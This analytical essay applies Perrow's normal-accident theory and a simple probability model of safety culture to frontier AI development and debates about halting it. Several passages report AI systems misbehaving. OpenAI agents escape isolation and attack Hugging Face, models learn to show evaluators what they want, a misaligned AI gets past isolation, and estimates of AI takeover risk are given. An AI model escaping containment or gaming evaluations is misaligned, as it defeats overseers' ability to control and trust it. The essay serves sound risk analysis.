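Perrow's theory depends on two properties of a system. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot quickly understand. Tight coupling means that one event follows another so fast, and in so fixed an order, that people have little chance to stop a failure from spreading. In *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia article, Perrow explains that systems with both properties are the most vulnerable:

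| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| **Mostly simple interactions** | Post office | Dam |
| **Many complex interactions** | University | Nuclear power plant |

When a dam breaks, people understand what is happening but cannot contain it. Universities have constant surprises, but their staff have time to find another teacher or reverse a bad decision.

The nuclear plant at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had neither advantage. Dick Piccard's *Book Review* (2011), written for a university course, describes the accident. On 28 March 1979, two pumps in the cooling system stopped, probably because a small water leak caused a false signal. Emergency pumps started, but maintenance workers had left their valves closed two days earlier, and a repair tag hid one of the lights that could have shown this. Pressure rose in the reactor, and a relief valve opened as designed but then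 failed to close. A light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the command to close it, so the operators thought it was shut.

These four failures took 13 seconds. Over the next 140 minutes, a third of the reactor's cooling water escaped through the valve. Other readings suggested that the system had too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency supply, as their training required. More than half of the core melted.

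Perrow points out that three of the four failures had happened before, and that the operators could have handled any one of them on its own. He calls the accident "normal" because it followed from the structure of the plant, not because he expected such accidents to be frequent.

### Why good management would not be enough

A careful organization can test every part of a plant but not every combination of failures. A system with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs of parts and about 166 million groups of three. Most of these combinations are harmless, but nobody can be sure which ones are harmful.

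Safety devices add parts to a system and more ways for failures to combine. One of the failures at Three Mile Island was in a newly installed safety device. Extracts from Perrow's book, collected in *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999* (2022), describe another example, from the American missile-warning system around 1980. The system constantly checked its lines to the command posts by sending test messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with the number of missiles set to zero. A faulty 46-cent chip changed some of the zeros to twos, and bomber crews started their engines.

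Perrow also thought that such systems place contradictory demands on managers. Because they are tightly coupled, they need central control, since an operator who departs from the planned steps may upset another part of the plant before anyone can react. But they are also complex, and only the people closest to an unexpected interaction can work out what is happening, so those people need discretion to act. At Three Mile Island, the operators followed their training and made the accident worse, but operators who are free to improvise can also do harm. Perrow saw no clear solution except an expensive redesign.

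Some organizations partly avoid this conflict by changing who is in charge. *Organizing for Reliability* describes groups with different authority structures for normal, busy and emergency times. This helps only if people recognize which situation they are in. At Three Mile Island, nobody understood the problem until a newcomer worked it out about two hours into the accident.

Perrow's own account of the warnings before Three Mile Island makes the accident look more preventable than he claimed. In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), he describes an incident at an Ohio plant 18 months earlier, in which the same kind of valve failed and the operators also cut back the emergency water. The Ohio plant was running at only 9% of capacity and was not damaged. Engineers at the company that built both reactors wanted to warn every plant with this equipment, but their memo got lost in another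 department. An engineer at another utility had also described the dangerous sequence in a report that reached the builder 11 months before the accident.

Kroll and colleagues could cite this as one more known hazard that nobody acted on. Perrow replied that such warnings stand out only in retrospect. Utilities sent the regulator about 2,000 reports of safety-related events a year, and it had no reasonable way to analyse them. His reply explains why people missed the warning, but it doesn't show that a better organization would have missed it. A company that followed up its own engineers' memo could probably have prevented this accident, though perhaps not the next one, which might have involved a different combination of failures.

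### Perrow's test for risky technologies

Perrow did not want to abolish every complex, tightly coupled system. He compared the harm a technology could do in an accident with the cost of the alternatives, and sorted technologies into three groups:

| What to do | Catastrophic potential and alternatives | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Abandon | High potential, cheap alternatives | Nuclear power, nuclear weapons |
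| Restrict | Somewhat lower potential or more expensive alternatives | Some marine transport, DNA research |
| Tolerate and improve | Low potential, expensive alternatives, or both | Chemical plants, air traffic control, mining |

Perrow was most concerned about bystanders and future generations, who usually have no say in the risk and get little in return. He also treated one large disaster as worse than many small ones. Suppose one technology kills ten people every year, and another has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of killing 10,000. Both have an expected toll of ten deaths a year, but Perrow would object much more strongly to the second.

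A 1985 review of Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* in the Columbia Journal of Environmental Law found his discussion of economic consequences vague and superficial. It also criticized him for leaving ordinary pollution out of his count of victims. That omission favours coal, one of his suggested alternatives to nuclear power, because pollution from coal plants kills people every year even without accidents.

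### The test applied to AI

#### Complexity and coupling

Frontier AI has many of the features Perrow associated with complexity, including hidden connections through shared equipment, feedback loops, indirect information and limited understanding of the process. At OpenAI in 2026, for example, supposedly isolated agents found each other through a shared software service. Developers who monitor a model by reading its chain of thought also rely on indirect information, much as the operators at Three Mile Island relied on a light that did not show the valve's position.

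Training a model is less tightly coupled than running a reactor. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat for days after operators stop the chain reaction, but a developer can pause training and restore an earlier copy of the model. OpenAI had days to stop its escaped agents in July, so the attack on Hugging Face was not a normal accident in Perrow's strict sense.

Deployment can be much more tightly coupled. People may connect AI systems that respond to each other faster than anyone can follow, or come to depend on a model so heavily that they can't switch it off. Nobody can take back a model's weights once they are published. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), about automation and nuclear weapons, argues that automation can tighten coupling and speed up events until people have no chance to intervene. It cites a 2007 software fault that made eight F-22 fighter jets lose navigation and some communications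 when they crossed the international date line.

Other researchers have applied the theory to AI more generally. According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), Maas argued in 2018 that even narrow AI is prone to normal accidents because it is complex, opaque and fast, and because its designers have competing objectives and are racing each other. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) argues that giving AI components a broader role makes a system harder to understand. It adds that centralizing a system reduces complexity but tightens coupling, while decentralizing does the reverse. If thousands of companies use one model, for example, engineers have less to understand, but a single fault can affect every company at once. These arguments give good reasons to expect surprises from AI, but they don't measure how often accidents will happen.

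#### The worst loss

The worst outcome would be human extinction or a permanent loss of control, which is beyond anything on Perrow's chart. His test depends much more on how bad an accident could be than on how likely it is. Used carelessly, it could be used to justify giving up any technology for which somebody can imagine a route to extinction. People who apply it to AI therefore need evidence that the route is credible, which brings them back to the dispute about alignment.

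#### The alternatives

How much people lose by choosing an alternative depends on what they want the AI to do. A hospital that wants help reading scans can use a narrow system that cannot act on its own. Someone who wants AI to compress decades of medical research into a few years has no close substitute and would have to wait, and some patients would die in the meantime.

The test therefore supports tolerating and improving the narrow system, and it gives a strong reason to restrict autonomous agents that can act on many other computers. It supports abandoning superintelligence if one thinks a catastrophe is credible and the benefits can wait, but restricting it if waiting would mean giving up a great deal.

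### What solving alignment would change

Perrow's objection holds even when every part is well understood. Engineers understood each valve and pump at Three Mile Island, but the operators could not understand how the failures of these parts had combined. Similarly, even if researchers learn to make every AI agent pursue what its developers intend, a large network of such agents could still fail in a way nobody foresaw. For example, one bank's aligned AI might sell assets to protect its customers. Other banks' AIs might detect the falling price and do the same, and the market could collapse within minutes.

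Solving alignment would answer the unsolved-science view but not Perrow's objection. Conversely, a developer who ran a single powerful AI on one isolated computer would have little to fear from Perrow's kind of accident, but would still be in great danger if the AI were misaligned and could get past the isolation.

Alignment would make normal accidents much less frightening, though. Aligned systems would not resist being switched off and might help operators understand what was going wrong. An accident among them could still be terrible, but people would have a better chance of recovering. Under Perrow's test, that lower catastrophic potential could be enough to move advanced AI from the group of technologies to abandon to the group to restrict.

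### The record of hazardous organizations

High-reliability researchers answered Perrow by citing the safety records of the organizations they had studied. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) draws on this work to argue that in high-risk uses, the people and the AI together must function as a high-reliability organization, so an AI developer has to design the human organization as well as the model.

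Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested the optimistic view on American nuclear weapons, which had a good safety record. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he examined accidents and near misses in the nuclear defence system and compared how well the two theories explained them. By Perrow's account, Sagan found high-reliability theory inadequate because training was ineffective, the military often failed to learn from accidents, and the interests of particular groups took priority over safety.

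But Sagan's near misses can be evidence either of luck or of robust defences, as Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) note in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. One way to tell the difference is to ask what stopped each incident. A designed defence stopped the false alarm caused by the faulty chip. Officers soon dismissed the warning because independent satellites and radars showed no missiles. At Three Mile Island, by contrast, the operators were lucky that somebody with a fresh view arrived before the rest of the core melted.

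Leveson and colleagues observe that no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than 60 years. That record can't rule out an annual risk of almost 5%, because even at 5% there would be about a one-in-20 chance of getting through 60 years without a detonation. For an accident that nobody could survive, a clean record of this length would be weak evidence of safety.

### Leveson's criticism of Perrow

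Leveson and colleagues agree with Perrow that complexity makes accidents more likely and that backup equipment has limits. They reject his conclusion that accidents are inevitable in whole industries. He put aircraft and nuclear weapons in his most dangerous category, but both have low accident rates. He put mining and most manufacturing in safer categories, although mining has historically been very dangerous.

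Leveson and colleagues think the main problem with Perrow's theory is that he defined complexity and coupling too vaguely. Perrow admitted in a footnote that he might have judged some systems to be loosely coupled partly because they had few accidents. If so, the low accident rate of those systems can't support his theory. He also classified whole industries, although designs within an industry can differ greatly. Leveson and colleagues say air traffic control is safe because engineers deliberately made it loosely coupled, with separate sectors and enough space between aircraft for controllers to correct mistakes.

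They also accuse both sides of confusing reliability with safety. Perrow shows that failures will sometimes combine unexpectedly, but such a combination may only stop the system harmlessly. Engineers can often remove the hazard itself, for example by replacing a toxic chemical with a safe one, and this can make the system simpler.

Perrow could accept much of this. He recommended making some systems simpler and more loosely coupled, and he cited a later study of chemical plants that measured both properties and supported his theory. With this correction, his claim applies to particular designs. An AI developer would have to show that its own design keeps failures separate and leaves people time to act. It could not rely on aviation's good record or another industry's bad one.

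### Nuclear power since 1984

In 1981 Perrow predicted about 16 more serious accidents or near accidents at American nuclear plants within five years. In 1985 the American regulator put the chance of an accident worse than Three Mile Island by 2005 at 50% or more, according to the Columbia review. No such accident happened in the United States in that time.

Reactors melted down at Chernobyl in 1986 and at Fukushima in 2011. But *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, notes that Perrow did not count Chernobyl as a normal accident, because he thought serious management failures had caused it. He said the same of Bhopal and Challenger. These three disasters therefore support the operational view more than they support his theory of normal accidents.

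Perrow attributed the small number of accidents before 1984 to the short time large reactors had been running. That explanation has weakened as reactors have accumulated thousands of years of combined operation. He could still say that normal accidents are rare by definition, but a theory without a predicted rate is hard to test. The history of nuclear power suggests that good design and management can keep such accidents much rarer than he expected. But people learned this over decades and through several accidents, and they could not learn the same way from an irreversible catastrophe.

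### Whether to halt AI

Yudkowsky and Soares would put superintelligence in Perrow's first group, and a pause by one company would not satisfy them. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call for an international agreement to ban the development of superintelligence everywhere, monitor the advanced chips that developers need, and enforce the rules against countries that break them.

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, supports a more flexible form of restraint. In an essay in his series on solving alignment, he argues that societies should at least be "building the brakes", so that they can slow AI development if they find stronger evidence that they need to. He thinks restraint is easier within a country, where a government can require safety cases and outside certification. International restraint is harder, though the specialized supply chain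 for AI chips gives governments some leverage.

A country can be better off holding back from building superintelligence if its rival does too, though many people assume that rushing is always better and that rivals will therefore always race. In Carlsmith's example, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds it first, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if both hold back. If your rival is going to rush, you have a reason to get there first. If your rival holds back, you should too, because rushing would raise the risk from 10% to 50%.

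If only extinction matters in this example, and rushing guarantees that you win, holding back is safer whenever your rival is more than 20% likely to hold back too. You would need more confidence if you also cared a lot about who ends up in power. The example also assumes that both governments believe in the danger, since a government that doesn't will rush regardless.

Amodei claims that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits will be great, and that people can build it safely. The first argument is strong against the United States stopping alone, but weaker against the ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want, which would also bind China. Amodei favours coordinating with China on AI safety while keeping controls on chip exports, so he evidently thinks that some agreement is possible. But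 a country that agrees to share information about incidents might not agree to inspections of its data centres, or keep to a ban if it could cheat unnoticed.

Perrow faced a similar argument about competition with Japan in genetic engineering. He replied that the public would get the same benefits whether it bought the products from American or Japanese companies. His reply holds for medicines, but not for a technology that could give its owner military power. Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison, and the major nuclear powers have kept theirs despite Perrow's advice to abandon them.

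Amodei's third reason matters most to the dispute about unsolved science. If people can build advanced AI safely by being careful, a permanent ban would give up its benefits unnecessarily. If they can't, the benefits he describes are not available yet, and a race with China would be to build something that neither country could control. His own proposals, which include legal limits on the speed of AI development, would put frontier AI in Perrow's group of technologies to restrict.

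Carlsmith worries that restraint could itself do harm. An international regime might concentrate power over AI among very few people, or give an advantage to authoritarian governments that ignored it. He accepts that these dangers could sometimes outweigh the benefits of restraint even if a significant risk of misalignment remained. He also disagrees with campaigners who want safety researchers to give up technical work and focus on restraint. A ban gives alignment researchers more time only if they can keep working, and some of their work requires experiments on capable models. Someone would have to decide which experiments were safe enough to allow, using the same incomplete science that had made the ban seem necessary.

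## How much safety culture is worth when alignment is easy, hard or impossible

If alignment is easy, much of the remaining danger comes from carelessness, and a careful developer can remove most of the danger from its own systems. If alignment is impossible, training a powerful enough system leads to catastrophe however careful the developer is, and the developer can avoid this only by not building the system. Nobody knows how hard alignment is, so any estimate of safety culture's value has to consider several cases.

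### Scales of difficulty

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes three scenarios for how hard alignment is. In optimistic scenarios, techniques that existed in 2023 are largely sufficient for alignment, and the main risks are misuse and social disruption. In intermediate scenarios, a catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In pessimistic scenarios, people cannot control a system much more capable than themselves, so they must not build one.

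The company planned a different response to each scenario. In an optimistic scenario, it might turn to helping policymakers with the wider effects of AI. In an intermediate one, it would look for safe training methods and spread them. In a pessimistic one, it would collect evidence that safety techniques cannot prevent a catastrophe and "sound the alarm". If the situation were almost that bad, the right course might be to halt AI progress while research continued.

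Sammy Martin's *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023) offers a finer scale. It ranks the possibilities by which technique would be enough to align an AI powerful enough to transform the world. The last column here is an inference from Martin's descriptions:

| Level | What would be enough | What a careful developer would do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost nothing: models do the commonsense version of what people ask | Avoid training on plainly bad goals |
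| 2–3 | Feedback from people, or from AI imitating people's feedback | Cover unusual cases and check that the feedback rewards the right thing |
| 4–5 | Supervision of work that people can't judge unaided, later improved by AI researchers | Fund this research and allow time to apply it |
| 6 | Supervision that also examines the model's internal processes | Keep some detectors out of training, as a check |
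| 7 | Experiments on dangerous models that people can still contain | Run the experiments behind very strong barriers |
| 8 | A theory, worked out in advance, of how models extend what they learn | Wait for the theory |
| 9 | A replacement for deep learning, the method behind today's models | Stop building powerful systems by current methods |
| 10 | Nothing | Never build a superintelligence |

Martin marks two important thresholds on this scale. Above level 3, good behaviour is no longer good evidence of alignment, because a model that understands its situation well enough to earn perfect scores has probably learned to show evaluators what they want to see. Above level 7, a system's abilities grow so suddenly that earlier methods stop working before anyone can react. In 2023 Martin placed both GPT-4 and the techniques developers were using between levels 2 and 3.

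The kind of discipline a developer needs varies across the levels in the table. At the easy levels, Martin's main worries include recklessness and institutional mistakes on technically easy problems, so a developer mostly needs the habits that would have caught OpenAI's reversed reward. At level 7, its staff would have to work more like people who handle dangerous pathogens, and resist training away the misbehaviour they were trying to understand. From level 8 upward, useful experiments are impossible or unsafe, so discipline mainly means waiting.

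A developer can't simply follow all this advice at once, because training with human feedback solves the problem at level 2 but makes a misaligned model look safe at level 6. It also makes that model more useful, so more people will rely on it.

### A simple model

The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. It has three quantities:

- *s* is the chance that an adequate alignment technique exists in time.
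- *e* is the chance that the developer carries it out correctly, if it exists.
- *d* is the chance that the developer holds back, if it does not exist.

The outcome is safe if there is a technique and the developer applies it correctly, or if there is none and the developer holds back:

$$P(\text{safe}) = s\,e + (1-s)\,d$$

Someone might arrive at *s* = 0.3 by giving the optimistic scenarios a 10% chance, the intermediate ones 40% and the pessimistic ones 50%, and by expecting researchers to succeed in half of the intermediate cases. Let *e* be 0.8 and *d* be 0.2, for a company that executes well but rarely stops. The chance of a safe outcome is then 0.24 + 0.14, or 0.38. Adding 0.2 to each quantity in turn gives:

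| Change | New P(safe) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| *s* rises from 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| *e* rises from 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.44 | 0.06 |
| *d* rises from 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.14 |

Perfect execution gains the least here, because it helps only in the 30% of cases where there is something to execute. The marginal values, meaning the gain per unit of each quantity, are:

$$\frac{\partial P}{\partial s} = e-d \qquad \frac{\partial P}{\partial e} = s \qquad \frac{\partial P}{\partial d} = 1-s$$

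When *s* is zero, P(safe) equals *d*, so it depends entirely on the willingness to stop. It equals *e* when *s* is one, so only execution matters then. With *e* at 0.8 and *d* at 0.2, P(safe) rises most from an extra point of *d* when *s* is below 0.4, of *s* when *s* is between 0.4 and 0.6, and of *e* when *s* is above 0.6. This comparison ignores the money and time needed to gain each point. A board might raise *d* with one binding decision, whereas raising *s* by the same amount could take a decade of research or prove impossible.

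Safety culture affects both execution (*e*) and restraint (*d*). If a better culture raises each by 0.1, the gain is 0.1*s* + 0.1(1 − *s*), which is 0.1 for every value of *s*. Such a culture is worth the same whether alignment is easy or impossible. A culture that improves only execution is worth 0.1*s*, which is 0.03 in the example and zero if no technique exists. Much of the disagreement between the two views arises because people have different kinds of safety culture in mind.

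If *d* is larger than *e*, then *e* − *d* is negative, and in the model discovering a technique makes catastrophe more likely. A company that would certainly have waited now goes ahead and may apply the technique incorrectly. This result is odd but somewhat plausible, since a published solution could give sloppy developers a reason to proceed. But the model assumes that waiting has no downside, and so ignores everything that people would gain from a well-aligned AI.

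### Recognizing that no technique exists

A developer holds back for lack of a technique only if it first recognizes the lack and then acts on it. If *r* is the chance that it recognizes the lack and *a* the chance that it acts once it has done so, then:

$$d = r\,a$$

A *d* of 0.2 could come from an *r* of 0.4 and an *a* of 0.5. Doubling either one raises *d* to 0.4, and doubling both raises it to 0.8. Verification research mainly improves *r*, and culture mainly improves *a*, so each makes the other more valuable. If *r* is only 0.05, a company with perfect resolve still stops 5% of the time. A company that always gives in to commercial pressure never stops, even if it can recognize the danger perfectly.

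Joe Carlsmith's *Paths and waystations in AI safety* similarly separates the difficulty of the problem from civilization's competence at dealing with it, and splits that competence into safety progress, risk evaluation and capability restraint. Safety progress corresponds roughly to *s* and *e* together, risk evaluation to *r*, and restraint to *a*. Carlsmith notes in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that much of his series had concentrated on safety progress.

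Unfortunately, *r* is probably lowest where it matters most. *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, a follow-up to the ten-level scale, argues that alignment becomes harder to verify as it becomes harder to achieve. Anthropic warned in 2023 that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. If so, good test results should barely change anyone's mind. Suppose someone gives the pessimistic scenario a 30% chance and the optimistic one 70%, and a new model would pass its tests 90% of the time in the pessimistic scenario and 95% in the optimistic one. After the model passes, the chance of the pessimistic scenario is still 29%.

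A 2025 post on Anthropic's alignment blog proposes a procedure that could make a developer more likely to recognize that alignment is failing. The developer audits a model several times during training, using several methods. If an audit shows signs of misalignment, staff look for the cause, rewind the training and try again. If they keep failing in consistent ways, they change plans and try to explain why alignment does not seem tractable.

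That last step is essential because repetition alone can produce false reassurance. Suppose that no attempt can yield an aligned model and that each audit wrongly passes a misaligned one 10% of the time. After ten attempts, there is a 65% chance that at least one model will have passed (1 − 0.9^10). A team that looks only at the final audit will think it has succeeded, but if it also counts the earlier failures, it has a much better chance of recognizing that it just kept trying until an audit made a mistake.

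A developer could also go ahead only when it has positive evidence that its technique works. To know when to stop, it would then need to notice only that it lacked this evidence, which is easier than discovering that no technique exists. Anthropic endorsed something like this in 2023, when it wrote that people should always act as though they might be in a pessimistic scenario unless they had sufficient evidence otherwise. A developer following this rule would sometimes hold back a system it could have built safely. The rule also fails if the evidence is misleading, so it reduces the need for verification research but doesn't remove it.

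### False confidence, partial success and rivals

The model assumes that people know roughly what *s* is. A developer that believes *s* is 0.9 when it is really 0.3 will value an extra point of execution nine times as highly as an extra point of restraint, although restraint would be worth more than twice as much as execution. Even a hard-working and sincere developer could therefore put most of its effort into the less useful half of safety culture.

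It also treats a technique as either adequate or not. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* argues that AI safety will take several imperfect protections used together (defence in depth) rather than a single brilliant insight. Martin notes that a technique also need not work on arbitrarily powerful systems. It might be enough to align an AI that can reduce the remaining risk, for instance by doing alignment research.

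Ryan Greenblatt doesn't think current safety methods would work on systems vastly more capable than people, and he expects that such systems might arrive quickly once AI automates AI research. He thinks the main hope of the AI companies that take this problem seriously is to use the AIs they build along the way to automate safety research too, so that their methods improve as fast as the systems do. He thinks this could fail, and has put the overall chance that misaligned AI takes over at around 40%.

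In the model's terms, Greenblatt hopes that *s* will rise during the process. The outcome then depends on a chain of handovers, in which each generation of AI helps align the next. If each handover has a 95% chance of going well, the chance that ten in a row go well is about 60%. Execution matters at every handover, and so does the willingness to stop when the checks are unconvincing. A company can therefore have good reason to proceed with one generation and hold back the next, which a single value of *d* can't represent.

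Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimates how the risk of AI takeover depends on the time available for safety work. Plan A assumes strong international cooperation and ten years for this work. In plan B, the US government secures one to three years. Plan C relies on a leading company using its lead of two to nine months, and plan D on a small team inside a company that mostly hasn't accepted the need for the work. His risk estimates run from 7% under plan A to 75% in a fifth case with even less political will. These are personal judgements, but Greenblatt evidently thinks that human choices could change the risk about tenfold, and that even the best of these plans would leave a risk that no other industry would accept.

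The formula also covers only one developer. When no technique exists, everyone able to build the dangerous system has to hold back. If each of four companies independently has a 20% chance of holding back, the chance that all four do is 0.2^4, or 0.16%. If one of them is certain to hold back, the chance rises to only 0.8%. Yudkowsky likewise argues that one developer's restraint changes little. In 2021 he predicted that if the first three groups with a dangerous system declined to run it at full power, a fourth would do so.

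A rule that binds everyone would help much more. If a law raised each of the four companies' chances of holding back to 0.95, the chance that all four held back would be 81%. This assumes that they decide independently, but companies watch each other, so one company's example may raise the others' chances somewhat. Yudkowsky accepted a reminder that pessimism about coordination can be self-fulfilling, because people who think it's impossible won't try.

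He also objected by asking what even a joint delay would be for if everyone died at the end of it. In the model, a temporary halt has lasting value only if *s* rises during it. Yudkowsky doubted that it would, because he saw no promising research direction, though he still preferred an extra year to none. Someone who shares Greenblatt's hopes for automated research has more reason to expect *s* to rise, provided the halt stops AI from building more capable successors but lets it work on safety.

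### What Amodei and Mowshowitz assume

In November 2026 Amodei rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He wrote that people can change the size of the risks, and that with the right choices "we can make them very small". His first claim holds in the model for every value of *s*, because choices determine *e* and much of *d*. Even if alignment is impossible, a developer that is certain to recognize this and stop will cause no catastrophe.

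The second part requires more. Suppose "very small" means a 1% risk and execution is perfect. If developers hold back only 20% of the time when they should (*d* = 0.2), *s* has to be almost 0.99. If *s* is only 0.3, *d* has to be almost 0.99. Amodei calls stopping AI development infeasible, which rules out a *d* that high for the world as a whole. His claim therefore seems to assume an *s* close to one, at least if developers slow down as he recommends. His promise that Anthropic would stop if safe AI came to look impossible raises *d* for only one company.

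Mowshowitz's criticism of 2 December is easiest to understand as a claim that *s* changes with the strength of the system. He thinks safeguards mostly work on today's systems, which implies a high *s* and makes operational excellence worth a great deal. His doubts about much stronger systems imply a low *s* on the present course. Neither man gives a number for *s*. Mowshowitz (2026) had already drawn much the same distinction in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He wrote that if the world mainly needs good execution and people who care about safety, Anthropic has some faults but can probably fix them, and that if the problems go well beyond that, the outlook is grim for everyone.

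At a low *s*, the promise to stop is the most valuable thing Anthropic has to offer, and Mowshowitz's sharpest question is about that promise. He sees no explanation of why Amodei thinks Anthropic would find out that it couldn't build AI safely (*r*), or why it would then stop (*a*). Anthropic's delay of its next model, with no incident to force it, is some evidence about *a*, but much weaker evidence of what the company would do if stopping meant giving up its business. The company's statement that pessimistic scenarios may look optimistic is a reason to worry about *r*.

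Mowshowitz also wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it. The question is useful because competition with rivals would then be no reason to continue. Someone who would still refuse to pause must think that *s* is already high, or that the benefits of AI justify a considerable risk.

Informed people disagree widely about *s*. According to Transformer, the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger still gives substantial weight to the hard cases, although he is somewhat sceptical of the very hardest.

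There may be a similar split inside Anthropic. An outside commenter on *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* guesses that Amodei and another leader put the risk of misalignment about five times lower than the commenter does, and the risk from totalitarian regimes about twice as high. The commenter thinks opinionated members of the alignment science team are closer to his or her own view. If the guess is right, the two leaders would see less need to stop than the commenter does, and more danger in stopping.

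Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, falls between the two men. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he agrees that people can make the risk very small, but thinks this will take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement, since the American lead over China is much shorter than that. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate with China. If that failed, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing the race. On this view, *s* is low for a system built in the next year or two and could be much higher for one built later.

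Lifland's group has modelled how much time Amodei's measures would gain:

| Measure | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait before using new models for AI research | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The group estimates that the six-week pretraining delay alone would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of the company's research continues. Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low. All of these estimates are uncertain, but if they are even roughly right, the pretraining delay gives alignment research almost no extra time, and its main benefit would have to come from the changes Anthropic makes to its security and training in those weeks. Lifland also sees the 14-day wait as useful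 practice for the company at slowing down.
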